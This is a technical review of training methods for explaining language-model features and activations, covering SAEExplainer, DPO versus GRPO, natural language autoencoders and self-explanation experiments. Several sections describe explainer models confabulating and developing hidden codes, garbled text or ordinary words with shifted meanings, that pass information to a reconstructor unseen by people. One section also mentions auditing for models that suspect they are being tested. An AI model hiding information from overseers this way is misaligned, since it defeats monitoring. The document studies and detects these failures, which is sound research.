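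Results varied little between training runs. Four runs at layer 29 of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own random seed and training features, reached generative accuracies between 39.8% and 41.9% on the same 100 test features. Their input scores ranged from 75% to 79% and their output scores from 67% to 71%.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and current models may well write better labels. Both wrote their labels in a single pass, with no testing and no selection of the best of six by activation. The results show that a small trained explainer, which reads no example texts, can match or beat much larger models used in the ordinary way.

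### What each stage added

At layer 15 of Llama, the first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26 points, the input score by 20.3 and the output score by 5. The second round raised all three again. He et al. write the first gain as "26%", but it has to mean percentage points to fit the other results. The final explainer scored 58.4%, so the warmed-up explainer must have scored below 32.4%, slightly less than the 33.9% scored by the labels it had learned to imitate. If the gain were a relative 26%, the warmed-up explainer would have scored well above those labels.

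Imitation therefore made the explainer about as good as its labels, and the activation feedback made it much better than them. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of better winning explanations from the effect of adding losing ones, because training introduced both at the same time.

The explanation of one Llama feature became narrower at each stage of training. The warmed-up explainer described the feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no text written from this description activated it strongly enough. After the first round, the explanation mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and eight in ten texts succeeded. The final version added the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and every text succeeded. Generative accuracy rewards this narrowing whether or not the feature also responds to other navies.

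He and colleagues also tried two ways of dividing 15,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. One used 10,000 for the warm-up and the same 5,000 for both rounds of DPO. The other used 5,000 for the warm-up and a new 5,000 for each round. The first did better, which He and colleagues attribute to a firmer initial mapping from vectors to words. Because the two splits differ in both warm-up size and feature reuse, the result shows that reusing features is workable, but not that reuse itself helps.

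### The dip in the middle layers

In Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues trained explainers at layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37. All three scores peaked at layer 12 and dipped at layer 20, halfway through the model. Gemma-2-27B had a similar dip at layer 22, the middle of three layers tested. He and colleagues suggest that intermediate features are harder to put into words.

The results for the other labels support this interpretation. The generative accuracy of Claude's labels fell from 44.4% at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B to 18.8% at layer 22, and that of the default labels fell from 37.6% to 16.2%. In Gemma-2-9B, these labels also did worse at layer 20 than at layer 31. They came from example texts, so a weakness in reading vectors can't explain the dips. The features or the SAEs are more likely causes, although each dip was observed at only one layer.

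At layers 29 and 37 of Gemma-2-9B, SAEExplainer's input score stayed above 80% while its output score fell to its lowest value. Meng and colleagues' explainers did worse on late layers, but their results did not show whether the features or the late injection caused this. SAEExplainer injects every vector early, and its input score shows no such decline. This suggests that late injection caused part of the problem, though Meng and colleagues measured agreement with labels instead of activations.

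### Training cost

Training an explainer for one layer of an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model took He and colleagues nine to eleven GPU-hours, and the 27-billion-parameter model takes about twice as long. Training a separate explainer for each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers would take about 420 GPU-hours.

Training also used 15,000 of the 16,384 features in an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, leaving only 1,384 that the explainer hadn't been trained on. The explainer can still write better explanations for the features in its training set, but it would have to work on other layers or SAEs for the training to benefit many more features. Meng and colleagues' explainer transferred to a second SAE of the same layer.

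### Selection, repeated DPO and online reinforcement learning

A researcher could also use the same six scores for best-of-six, which keeps the top explanation and leaves the explainer unchanged, or for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that uses all six. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO in which each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

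| Score | Best-of-six | SAEExplainer's DPO pair | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Kept | Winner | +10.8 |
| 18 | Discarded | Unused | +8.8 |
| 12 | Discarded | Loser | +2.8 |
| 5 | Discarded | Unused | −4.2 |
| 0 | Discarded | Unused | −9.2 |
| 0 | Discarded | Unused | −9.2 |

DPO makes the explanation that scored 12 less likely relative to the winner, while GRPO makes it slightly more likely because it scored above average. GRPO also rewards the explanation that scored 18 almost as much as the one that scored 20, which is sensible when the difference may be luck. But GRPO uses the size of the scores, so without rescaling, a feature whose activations reach 200 would affect the weights far more than one that peaks at 5. DPO avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

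Best-of-six needs no training, but it requires 24 new texts for every feature, or about 393,000 for all 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Two rounds of DPO on 5,000 features used 240,000 texts, and the trained explainer needs no more texts after that. He and colleagues don't report how the best of six explanations from the warmed-up explainer would score. That comparison would show how much training adds beyond selection.

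Training also requires choosing how often the explainer writes new candidates. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on answers from the original model only (offline), from a copy updated every few steps (semi-online), and from the current model at every step (online). The table gives accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

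| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new copy every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on answers from an outdated model gave much worse results, but on mathematics, updating the model that generates the answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. SAEExplainer updates its candidates once, between its two rounds. With 16 pairs per step, a single pass over 5,000 pairs takes about 310 steps, so its update schedule falls between the offline and semi-online settings, and more frequent updates might improve it. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did no better than using one random pair, so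 SAEExplainer may lose less than it seems to by leaving four candidates unused.

More updates would have drawbacks. In all the semi-online and online runs on mathematics, the model's choice of next token became much less varied. If an explainer writes six nearly identical explanations of a feature, they provide little or no training signal, because SAEExplainer's spread test removes the feature and GRPO's advantages shrink towards zero. Online training would also have to wait for the generator and the target model at every step, whereas SAEExplainer can score a whole round of candidates in advance.

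The activation score suits repeated training because the target model and the SAE stay frozen, so the same text always gets the same activation, however much the explainer changes. When the reward comes from a second model that learns alongside the explainer, the same text can get different rewards as training proceeds. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses such a reward and reports training problems that a fixed reward model does not cause.

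## Rewarding explanations from which the activation can be rebuilt

SAEExplainer's reward works because a feature assigns a number to every text, and a higher number means a better match. The residual stream at one token is a vector that mixes everything the target model represents at that point, so it provides no such number. A natural language autoencoder scores an explanation of this vector by testing whether a second model can rebuild the vector from the explanation alone.

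Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic's shorter account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes using it to audit new models before release, for example to find signs that a model suspects it is being tested even when its output doesn't show it. The method was designed for whole activations, but it sometimes gives sensible descriptions of SAE features too.

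### From a vector to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies activations from a single layer, often about two thirds of the way through. The verbalizer receives an activation and explains it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and outputs a vector of the same size as the original activation.

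The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale the activation to a fixed length much greater than an ordinary embedding's. They suggest that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one under study. A learned linear map then turns the reconstructor's activation at the final token into the rebuilt vector.

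Let $h$ be an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ an explanation that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's output. Training minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\big].$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\|h - \bar h\|_2^2},$$

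where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, a loss of 0.15 gives an FVE of 0.7.

### One training step

The two models need different kinds of training. The reconstructor can be trained with ordinary regression because it outputs a vector that changes smoothly as the model's weights change. The explanation is the input, the original activation is the target, and the derivative of the error shows how to adjust each weight.

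The verbalizer outputs discrete tokens. A tiny change to its weights changes each token's probability but usually leaves the sampled text the same, so the error has no useful derivative with respect to those weights. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished text, which here is the negative of the error, $r = -\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2$.

For open-weight models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO on a group of explanations of the same activation. In its standard form, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage of explanation $i$ is

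$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the activation comes from the end of the text "After the flood, the town rebuilt its". The table gives four invented explanations. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction.

| Explanation | Cosine similarity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
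| A report on a town rebuilding after a flood | 0.90 | −0.20 | +1.34 |
| A Norwegian town repairs its harbour after a flood | 0.80 | −0.40 | +0.45 |
| A report on some kind of disaster | 0.70 | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| A recipe for soup | 0.60 | −0.80 | −1.34 |

The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. Leaving out some refinements, GRPO moves the verbalizer's weights in the direction

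$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla \log AV(z_i \mid h),$$

which makes the two explanations about floods more likely and the other two less likely. Norway and the harbour are inventions, yet that explanation gains probability while a vaguer, true one loses it. Every token in an explanation receives the same advantage, so this step reinforces "Norwegian" as strongly as "flood". Over many activations, luck of this kind should average out, but an invention that regularly helps the reconstructor will keep its reward.

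The reconstructor takes its regression step on the same four explanations, with $h$ as the target for each, so the scorer changes along with the explainer.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) sampled eight explanations per activation and trained for 500 steps on Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply a logarithm to the reward. They added it to limit the effect of unusually large errors, a reason that no longer holds now that every activation is scaled to length 1. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower but the explanations were better written.

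### The warm start on summaries

This process can't start from two unmodified copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received a later layer's activation in place of an embedding and so writes nonsense. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose, because the two models had learned to pass information through text that no person could read.

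Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised fine-tuning. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

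The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports an FVE of 0.752 for the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer on the kind of text used in training.

Claude is given the text but not the activation, so each summary is a guess about what the activation contains. A summary may include a name from early in the text that the activation at the last token no longer represents. Training the verbalizer to reproduce such summaries could teach it to supply plausible names whether or not it can read them from the activation.

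The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, also persists through training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues cite a study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which different warm starts led to similar reconstruction accuracy but different levels of plausibility. The reconstruction reward alone therefore doesn't determine which of many possible texts the verbalizer writes.

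### The penalty that keeps the text readable

During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from a reference model. The usual form, as given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(z \mid h) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid h)\big].$$

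Here $\pi$ is the verbalizer in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference (the warmed-up verbalizer in the standard recipe) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the verbalizer gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, writing that word contributes 0.69 to the estimate. A meaningless string with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001 contributes 8.5. The penalty is therefore large for garbled text but may be close to zero for an ordinary word that is false.

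Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the explanations carry little hidden information in their exact wording or order.

A code can also consist of ordinary words with the wrong meanings. If "Norwegian" has come to signal a flood, a French translation will still contain the word for "Norwegian", and the reconstructor will still decode it as a flood. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks, where he could check every claim exactly. In these runs, 53–89% of the false words affected the reconstruction. That share fell to 8–23% when he substituted a reconstructor that had never been trained on the verbalizer's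 output, while true claims kept their effect. The tasks used fixed templates with a few slots to fill, so the results show that such codes can arise but not how common they are in ordinary text.

### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed nearly the same method. He trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, after a warm start on answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens. GRPO compared four descriptions per activation, with the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations as the reward. The KL penalty was computed against the original language model without the injected activation, so it only pushed the descriptions toward text that is likely under that model.

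Average similarity reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.4. The variance of vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1, so the FVE would be at most 0.6.

When Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet one description kept the structure of a problem in which Alice gives Bob apples but changed the details, so that Sarah was giving away marbles. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of it.

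Descriptions also leave out information that the activation holds. Linear classifiers trained on final-token activations beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's tests. On sentiment, for instance, the classifier scored 88.5% and the descriptions 72.5%. For sums with two-digit answers, a classifier always identified the answer's first digit from the activation, while the descriptions contained that digit about half the time and never gave the whole answer.

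The opposite problem is harder to detect. If the verbalizer can infer the text from the activation, it may solve a sum itself and report an answer that the target model had not yet computed.

### False details and true themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer's false claims confabulations. They ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from its output and judge whether each was true. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that was not mentioned in a passage about Korean historical records.

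They also compared explanations of the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several of these positions were more likely to be true, so they treat repetition as a sign of reliability. This may be partly because themes recur more than details do. But neighbouring activations come from nearly the same context, so the verbalizer could repeat a wrong guess at several positions.

On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. For a single claim, the change in error was too noisy to be more than weak evidence of whether the claim was true.

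Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer helps explain this. He replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive, since a related check succeeded only 28% of the time at detecting a topic that the activation was known to encode. But paraphrasing also did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject. Classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than they recovered general subjects, so many of the missing details were probably not in the activations.

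In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training, though the reward might be expected to reduce it because true claims help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation and writing defects rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Confabulation and the FVE both tend to rise as training goes on, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

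Across four verbalizers that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The explanations were still informative, since a language model given only the explanations chose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The source text is also an imperfect standard for a method meant to reveal what a model has not written, because a correct statement about the target model's plans may count as unsupported if nothing in the text implies it.

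### What better reconstruction fails to reward

The reconstructor has to commit to one vector of length 1. It does best by pointing that vector in the direction of the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. If $\mu(z)$ is that average, Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible expected error for explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|_2.$$

Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. An average of zero has no direction, so every vector of length 1 is an equally good guess. The best possible error is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, so the explanation earns no reward even though it is true and informative.

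Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards the explanation for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, "horizontal" is now enough to show that the activation points right. Compared with the standard reward, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Accuracy on questions about the source text changed by less than a percentage point. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, since this reward doesn't check them against the text either.

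Longer training can also make explanations less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations revealed a book's historical period or a plausible technique for solving a mathematics problem. Results on both tests improved over the first 100 training steps and then declined, although the reward kept rising. One possible reason is that explanations have a limited number of tokens, so training replaces facts that an auditor wants with facts that help more with reconstruction.

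Training for 50 extra steps with a language model judge that rewards true claims and penalises false ones reduced false claims. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is hard to prove false. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it does not directly protect against false claims about the model's reasoning.

### Verbalizers applied to SAE features

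A verbalizer trained this way learns from whole activations, in which many features are active at once. A decoder direction represents only one feature, so although it has the same number of dimensions as an activation, it may lie far from any vector in the verbalizer's training data.

Lin and Chanin (2026), two members of the team behind Neuronpedia, passed SAE vectors to Gemma's verbalizer in *Natural Language Autoencoders* without changing anything else and got "passable explanations for some SAE features". They describe the experiment as unscientific and don't know why it sometimes works. The explanation they published as an example resembles a label that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from texts that activate the feature. They don't report a success rate, and readers can't estimate one from an example chosen for display.

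Lin and Chanin also tried using the reconstructor to score existing labels. It turns a label into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the feature's. Scores were almost always very low, which they think was probably due to a conceptual error. The error may be comparing a reconstructed activation, which can combine many features, with the vector for just one. If an activation is the sum of 50 perpendicular components of equal length, its cosine similarity with any one of them is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14, so even a perfect reconstruction of an activation that contains the feature would score badly.

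Subtracting one reconstruction from another might help, because most of what they share would cancel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already use such differences to steer a model. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation of a half-written rhyme, subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one, and added the result to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

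Lin and Chanin had more success comparing a label with the verbalizer's explanation of the same feature, especially with that explanation's last paragraph. But this measures only whether the two explanations agree, and both could be wrong.

Other tests give limited support for using verbalizers on feature directions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses word analogies to show compositional structure in how verbalizers turn vectors into words, so they can handle more than activations recorded from a text. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* mixes each decoder direction with an average activation to make it look more like the verbalizer's usual input. Without this step, Gemma's verbalizer often described the feature's final token as "e.g.". In a cross-model test on 45 features, mixing increased agreement with another verbalizer's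 explanations, but the test did not check any of the explanations against the features' activations.

A simple experiment is still missing, which is to write texts from the verbalizer's explanations and measure how many activate the feature. The closest available result is discouraging, since Activation Oracles had low generative accuracy in He and colleagues' comparison. A verbalizer could do better, but the evidence that it describes SAE features accurately is still mostly anecdotal.

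### Reconstruction compared with activation

Neither SAEExplainer's reward nor the reconstruction reward uses a reference label, but both methods use machine-written text for their warm start. Meng and colleagues' explainer learns from labels throughout training.

| | Activation reward | Reconstruction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vector explained | An SAE feature's decoder direction | A whole activation |
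| Needed for scoring | A text generator, the target model and the SAE | A reconstructor |
| Scorer during training | Frozen | Learns alongside the explainer |
| Labels used in the reward | None | None |
| Text used in the warm start | Neuronpedia labels | Claude's summaries |
| Errors it can miss | Omitted triggers | False details that the reconstructor ignores |

The two rewards can differ greatly for the same explanation. For example, an explanation might describe the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" as "the word 'stop' in bus timetables". A reconstructor that has learned to ignore the timetables might rebuild the feature's direction well and give a high reward. A generator would write about buses, which wouldn't activate the feature, so the activation reward would be close to zero.

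The narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" earns as high an activation reward as the correct one. A reconstruction reward would also penalise it for omitting "won't" if the SAE had another feature that responded only to "don't stop", because the two features would need different descriptions. If no other feature were similar, the short description would identify the direction well enough.

Training a verbalizer only on decoder directions would make identification too easy. An SAE with 16,384 features has fewer features than a typical language model's vocabulary has tokens, so the verbalizer could give each feature a one-word name and the reconstructor could memorise the list. The KL penalty would discourage this, and testing on features left out of training would reveal it. Whole activations are too varied for such a list.

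Reconstruction does have one potential advantage for features. A feature's decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream, and therefore its direct effect on the output. If mentioning that effect helps the reconstructor find the right direction, explanations that mention it will receive a higher reward. The activation reward doesn't encourage this, because it depends only on which texts activate the feature.

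Training for reconstruction also takes much more compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. SAEExplainer needs about 20 GPU-hours for one layer of a model this size. The extra compute produces a verbalizer that can describe any activation from its layer, including combinations of features that no SAE label covers.

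## Whether a model explains its own features best

He et al., Pepper et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. all use the target model, or a copy of it, as the explainer. One reason is convenience, since a feature's vector already has the right number of dimensions. A more ambitious reason is that a model may be able to describe its own features better than any other model can. If so, using a larger model that writes better could make the explanations worse.

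### The privileged access hypothesis

Li and colleagues call this idea the privileged access hypothesis. In their version, models trained to explain their own internal computations do so "more accurately than other models trained to explain them". Let $Q(E, M)$ be the accuracy of an explainer that starts as model $E$ and learns to explain target model $M$. The hypothesis is then

$$Q(M, M) > Q(E, M) \quad \text{for every other model } E.$$

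Barez and colleagues define privileged access differently, as a model's ability to use internal information that nobody can reliably recover from its behaviour alone. The difference matters because Li and colleagues give every explainer the feature's vector, so the explainers all have the same information and the experiment tests which one uses it best.

A weaker claim could explain the same results. A vector from Llama has its meaning in Llama's residual stream, so a copy of Llama can use it immediately, whereas Qwen has to learn a translation as well as the task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) takes the view that a model's advantage at explaining itself is a consequence of the architecture, because explaining another model requires extra alignment between the two spaces.

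If only matching spaces matter, a close relative of the target model should explain the target's features as well as the target does, and a good enough translation between spaces should remove an unrelated model's disadvantage. If the target has privileged access, it should still explain its own features better than either of the other models.

### Five explainers for one target model

Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models to write the Neuronpedia labels for Llama Scope features of Llama-3.1-8B: Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, its chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B.

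For Qwen and the 70B model, a learned matrix $\Pi_\ell$ first converts each feature's vector $v$ from layer $\ell$ of the target model into the explainer's space. The three smaller Llama models need no such matrix. If $y_v$ is the feature's label, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p_E(y_v \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big].$$

The test set contains 1,550 held-out features, 50 from each of 31 layers. GPT-4.1-mini rates how similar each explanation is to the label, and a simulator provides a simulation score. Two harder tests use vectors unlike those in training. One uses full residual-stream activations, and the other uses differences between activations on paired inputs, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". These vectors have no labels, so the explanations receive only a simulation score, which treats the dot product of the vector and the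 residual stream as the activation.

The table also includes the two baselines mentioned earlier: nearest-neighbour labels and the best of five SelfIE explanations from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Label similarity | Simulation: SAE features | Simulation: full activations | Simulation: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
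| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank fine-tuning | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
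| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Llama-3.1-8B is clearly better than Qwen at explaining its own features. It also beats the 70B model by about 12 points on label similarity when the larger model starts from a random projection. But Llama-3-8B and the chat version have slightly higher label similarity than Llama-3.1-8B, by about one standard error, and Llama-3-8B does about as well on the other tests.

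The hypothesis fails when Gemma-2-9B is the target model, because a different model, its chat version Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, explained its features best. The chat version reached a label similarity of 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the abilities gained in instruction tuning mattered more than the slight mismatch it caused between the two Gemma models' activations.

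### What an aligned projection changes

The two 70B results test the weaker claim most directly. In one run, the projection started from random numbers. In the other, Li and colleagues first fitted it on ordinary web text to approximate the large model's activations from the small model's activations on the same tokens. This gave the large model a better starting point for translation without training it on more labels.

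Both runs used low-rank fine-tuning, so the fairest comparison is with the low-rank version of Llama-3.1-8B. Alignment closed 84% of the gap in label similarity, 56% on full activations and 39% on activation differences. On simulation scores for SAE features, it left a gap of 0.4 points, well within the noise.

The remaining gaps could reflect privileged access, but the alignment was also far from perfect. Li and colleagues measured how similarly each SAE direction responds to text in the explainer and in the target model. The correlation was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.54 for the 70B model after alignment, and approximately zero for Qwen. The four models' scores on full activations follow the same order, at 49.3, 46.9, 33.8 and 21.1. The weaker claim predicts this pattern, but four models that also differ in other ways are not enough to establish a general rule.

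Qwen never received a fitted projection, so nobody knows how much of its six-point deficit in label similarity would remain with one. Trained Qwen scored 21.1 on full activations, less than half the score of the untrained Llama in the SelfIE baseline, which suggests that the translation was poor. A projection learned only from labelled SAE directions may not work for other vectors.

### Learning from a thousand features per layer

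The target model's largest advantage is that it needs less training data. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached a label similarity of about 54 (71% of its final score). Qwen reached about 25 (35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's), and the nearest-neighbour baseline reached about 32 (55%). Llama's score was already close to the 58.5 that the baseline reached with all the data, which is why Li and colleagues call self-explanation about a hundred times more data-efficient.

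Qwen's deficit therefore shrinks from about 29 points to six as the data grows. This is what would happen if Qwen had to learn a translation first, and the mathematics of the projection shows why that takes so many examples. If $g_v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected vector $\Pi_\ell v$, the gradient for the projection is

$$\nabla_{\Pi_\ell} \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_v\big[g_v v^\top\big].$$

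Every update to the projection is a combination of training vectors, so any part of a new vector that is perpendicular to all of them is still mapped by the projection's random initial weights. The target model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and 1,024 examples can cover at most a quarter of them. SAE directions are not spread evenly, so a new feature may still fall mostly within the covered part. A copy of the target model doesn't have this problem.

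This efficiency is useful whatever its cause. Someone who can get accurate labels for only a few thousand features should probably train the target model or a closely related one, even if a larger model would do as well with more labels.

### Better than the reference labels

The low-rank explainer's small lead over its own reference labels in simulation (45.6 against 43.3) is statistically significant. Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored zero for similarity to the reference label. They attributed about 44% of these failures to poor reference labels and 28% to clear mistakes by the explainer. The rest came from judge errors and from features that activate too rarely to describe well. In one case, the label described technical terms related to computation, while the explainer correctly described phrases of comparison or contrast, such as "rather than".

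The 70B model with an aligned projection also scored above the labels, at 45.2, even though it was explaining another model's features. Scoring above the labels is therefore not good evidence that a model consulted its own knowledge of the feature, because training can average out random errors in labels whichever model is trained. Label quality also matters. Pepper and colleagues' simplest adapter had a hit rate of 46.1% on Llama Scope features when they trained it on Llama Scope labels, and 47.6% when they trained it on Goodfire's labels for a different SAE.

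### Explaining another model's features

If a translation is all that another model lacks, one good explainer could serve many target models. Meng and colleagues tested this with the explainer they had built from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They ran the same unlabelled text through a smaller Gemma and the large one, then fitted an affine map $A(x) = Wx + b$ from the small model's activations to the large model's. A decoder direction is a change in an activation, so they convert it with

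$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv.$$

The offset $b$ cancels, so the large explainer receives $Wv$. It has not been trained on the small model's labels. The table gives the percentage agreement with reference labels for this explainer and for explainers built from the small models themselves.

| Features from | Explainer | Broad set | Low-index gold | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B itself | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |
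| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with map | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B itself | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with map | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |

The large explainer matches or slightly beats the 1B model on the 1B model's own features, but loses to the 4B model by five to seven points. Its lead over the 1B model is not robust. It learned from twice as many labelled features as the small explainers (48,000 against 24,000). Another version of the 1B explainer, trained on 12,000, scored 19.6% on the broad set. Meng and colleagues also used the low-index set to choose which version of the map to keep, which favours the large explainer on that set.

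The loss to the 4B model may be a sign of privileged access, or the map may have distorted the vectors. Fitting the map to ordinary text minimises its average error over tokens. A feature active on one token in ten thousand contributes almost nothing to that average, so the map can convert the feature's direction badly while barely raising the average error. The models share a tokenizer and belong to the same family, which should make converting vectors between them easier than usual.

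The 45-feature test of Gemma's verbalizer, a small forum experiment, used features from a different model family. A linear map fitted from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B converted Qwen SAE directions for use with Gemma's verbalizer. The resulting explanations were more similar to the ones Qwen's verbalizer wrote for the same features than to the ones it wrote for other features. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.16, or 0.21 when an average activation was mixed in. Some meanings changed. For example, a feature for food and recipes was explained as one for preparing mushrooms.

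Drift is unsurprising because the map was fitted to only 800 sentences, with one averaged vector for each, so it can use at most 800 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. The experiment shows that some of a feature's meaning survives translation between model families, but it can't show whether Gemma explains Qwen's features as well as Qwen does, because Gemma's explanations are judged against Qwen's.

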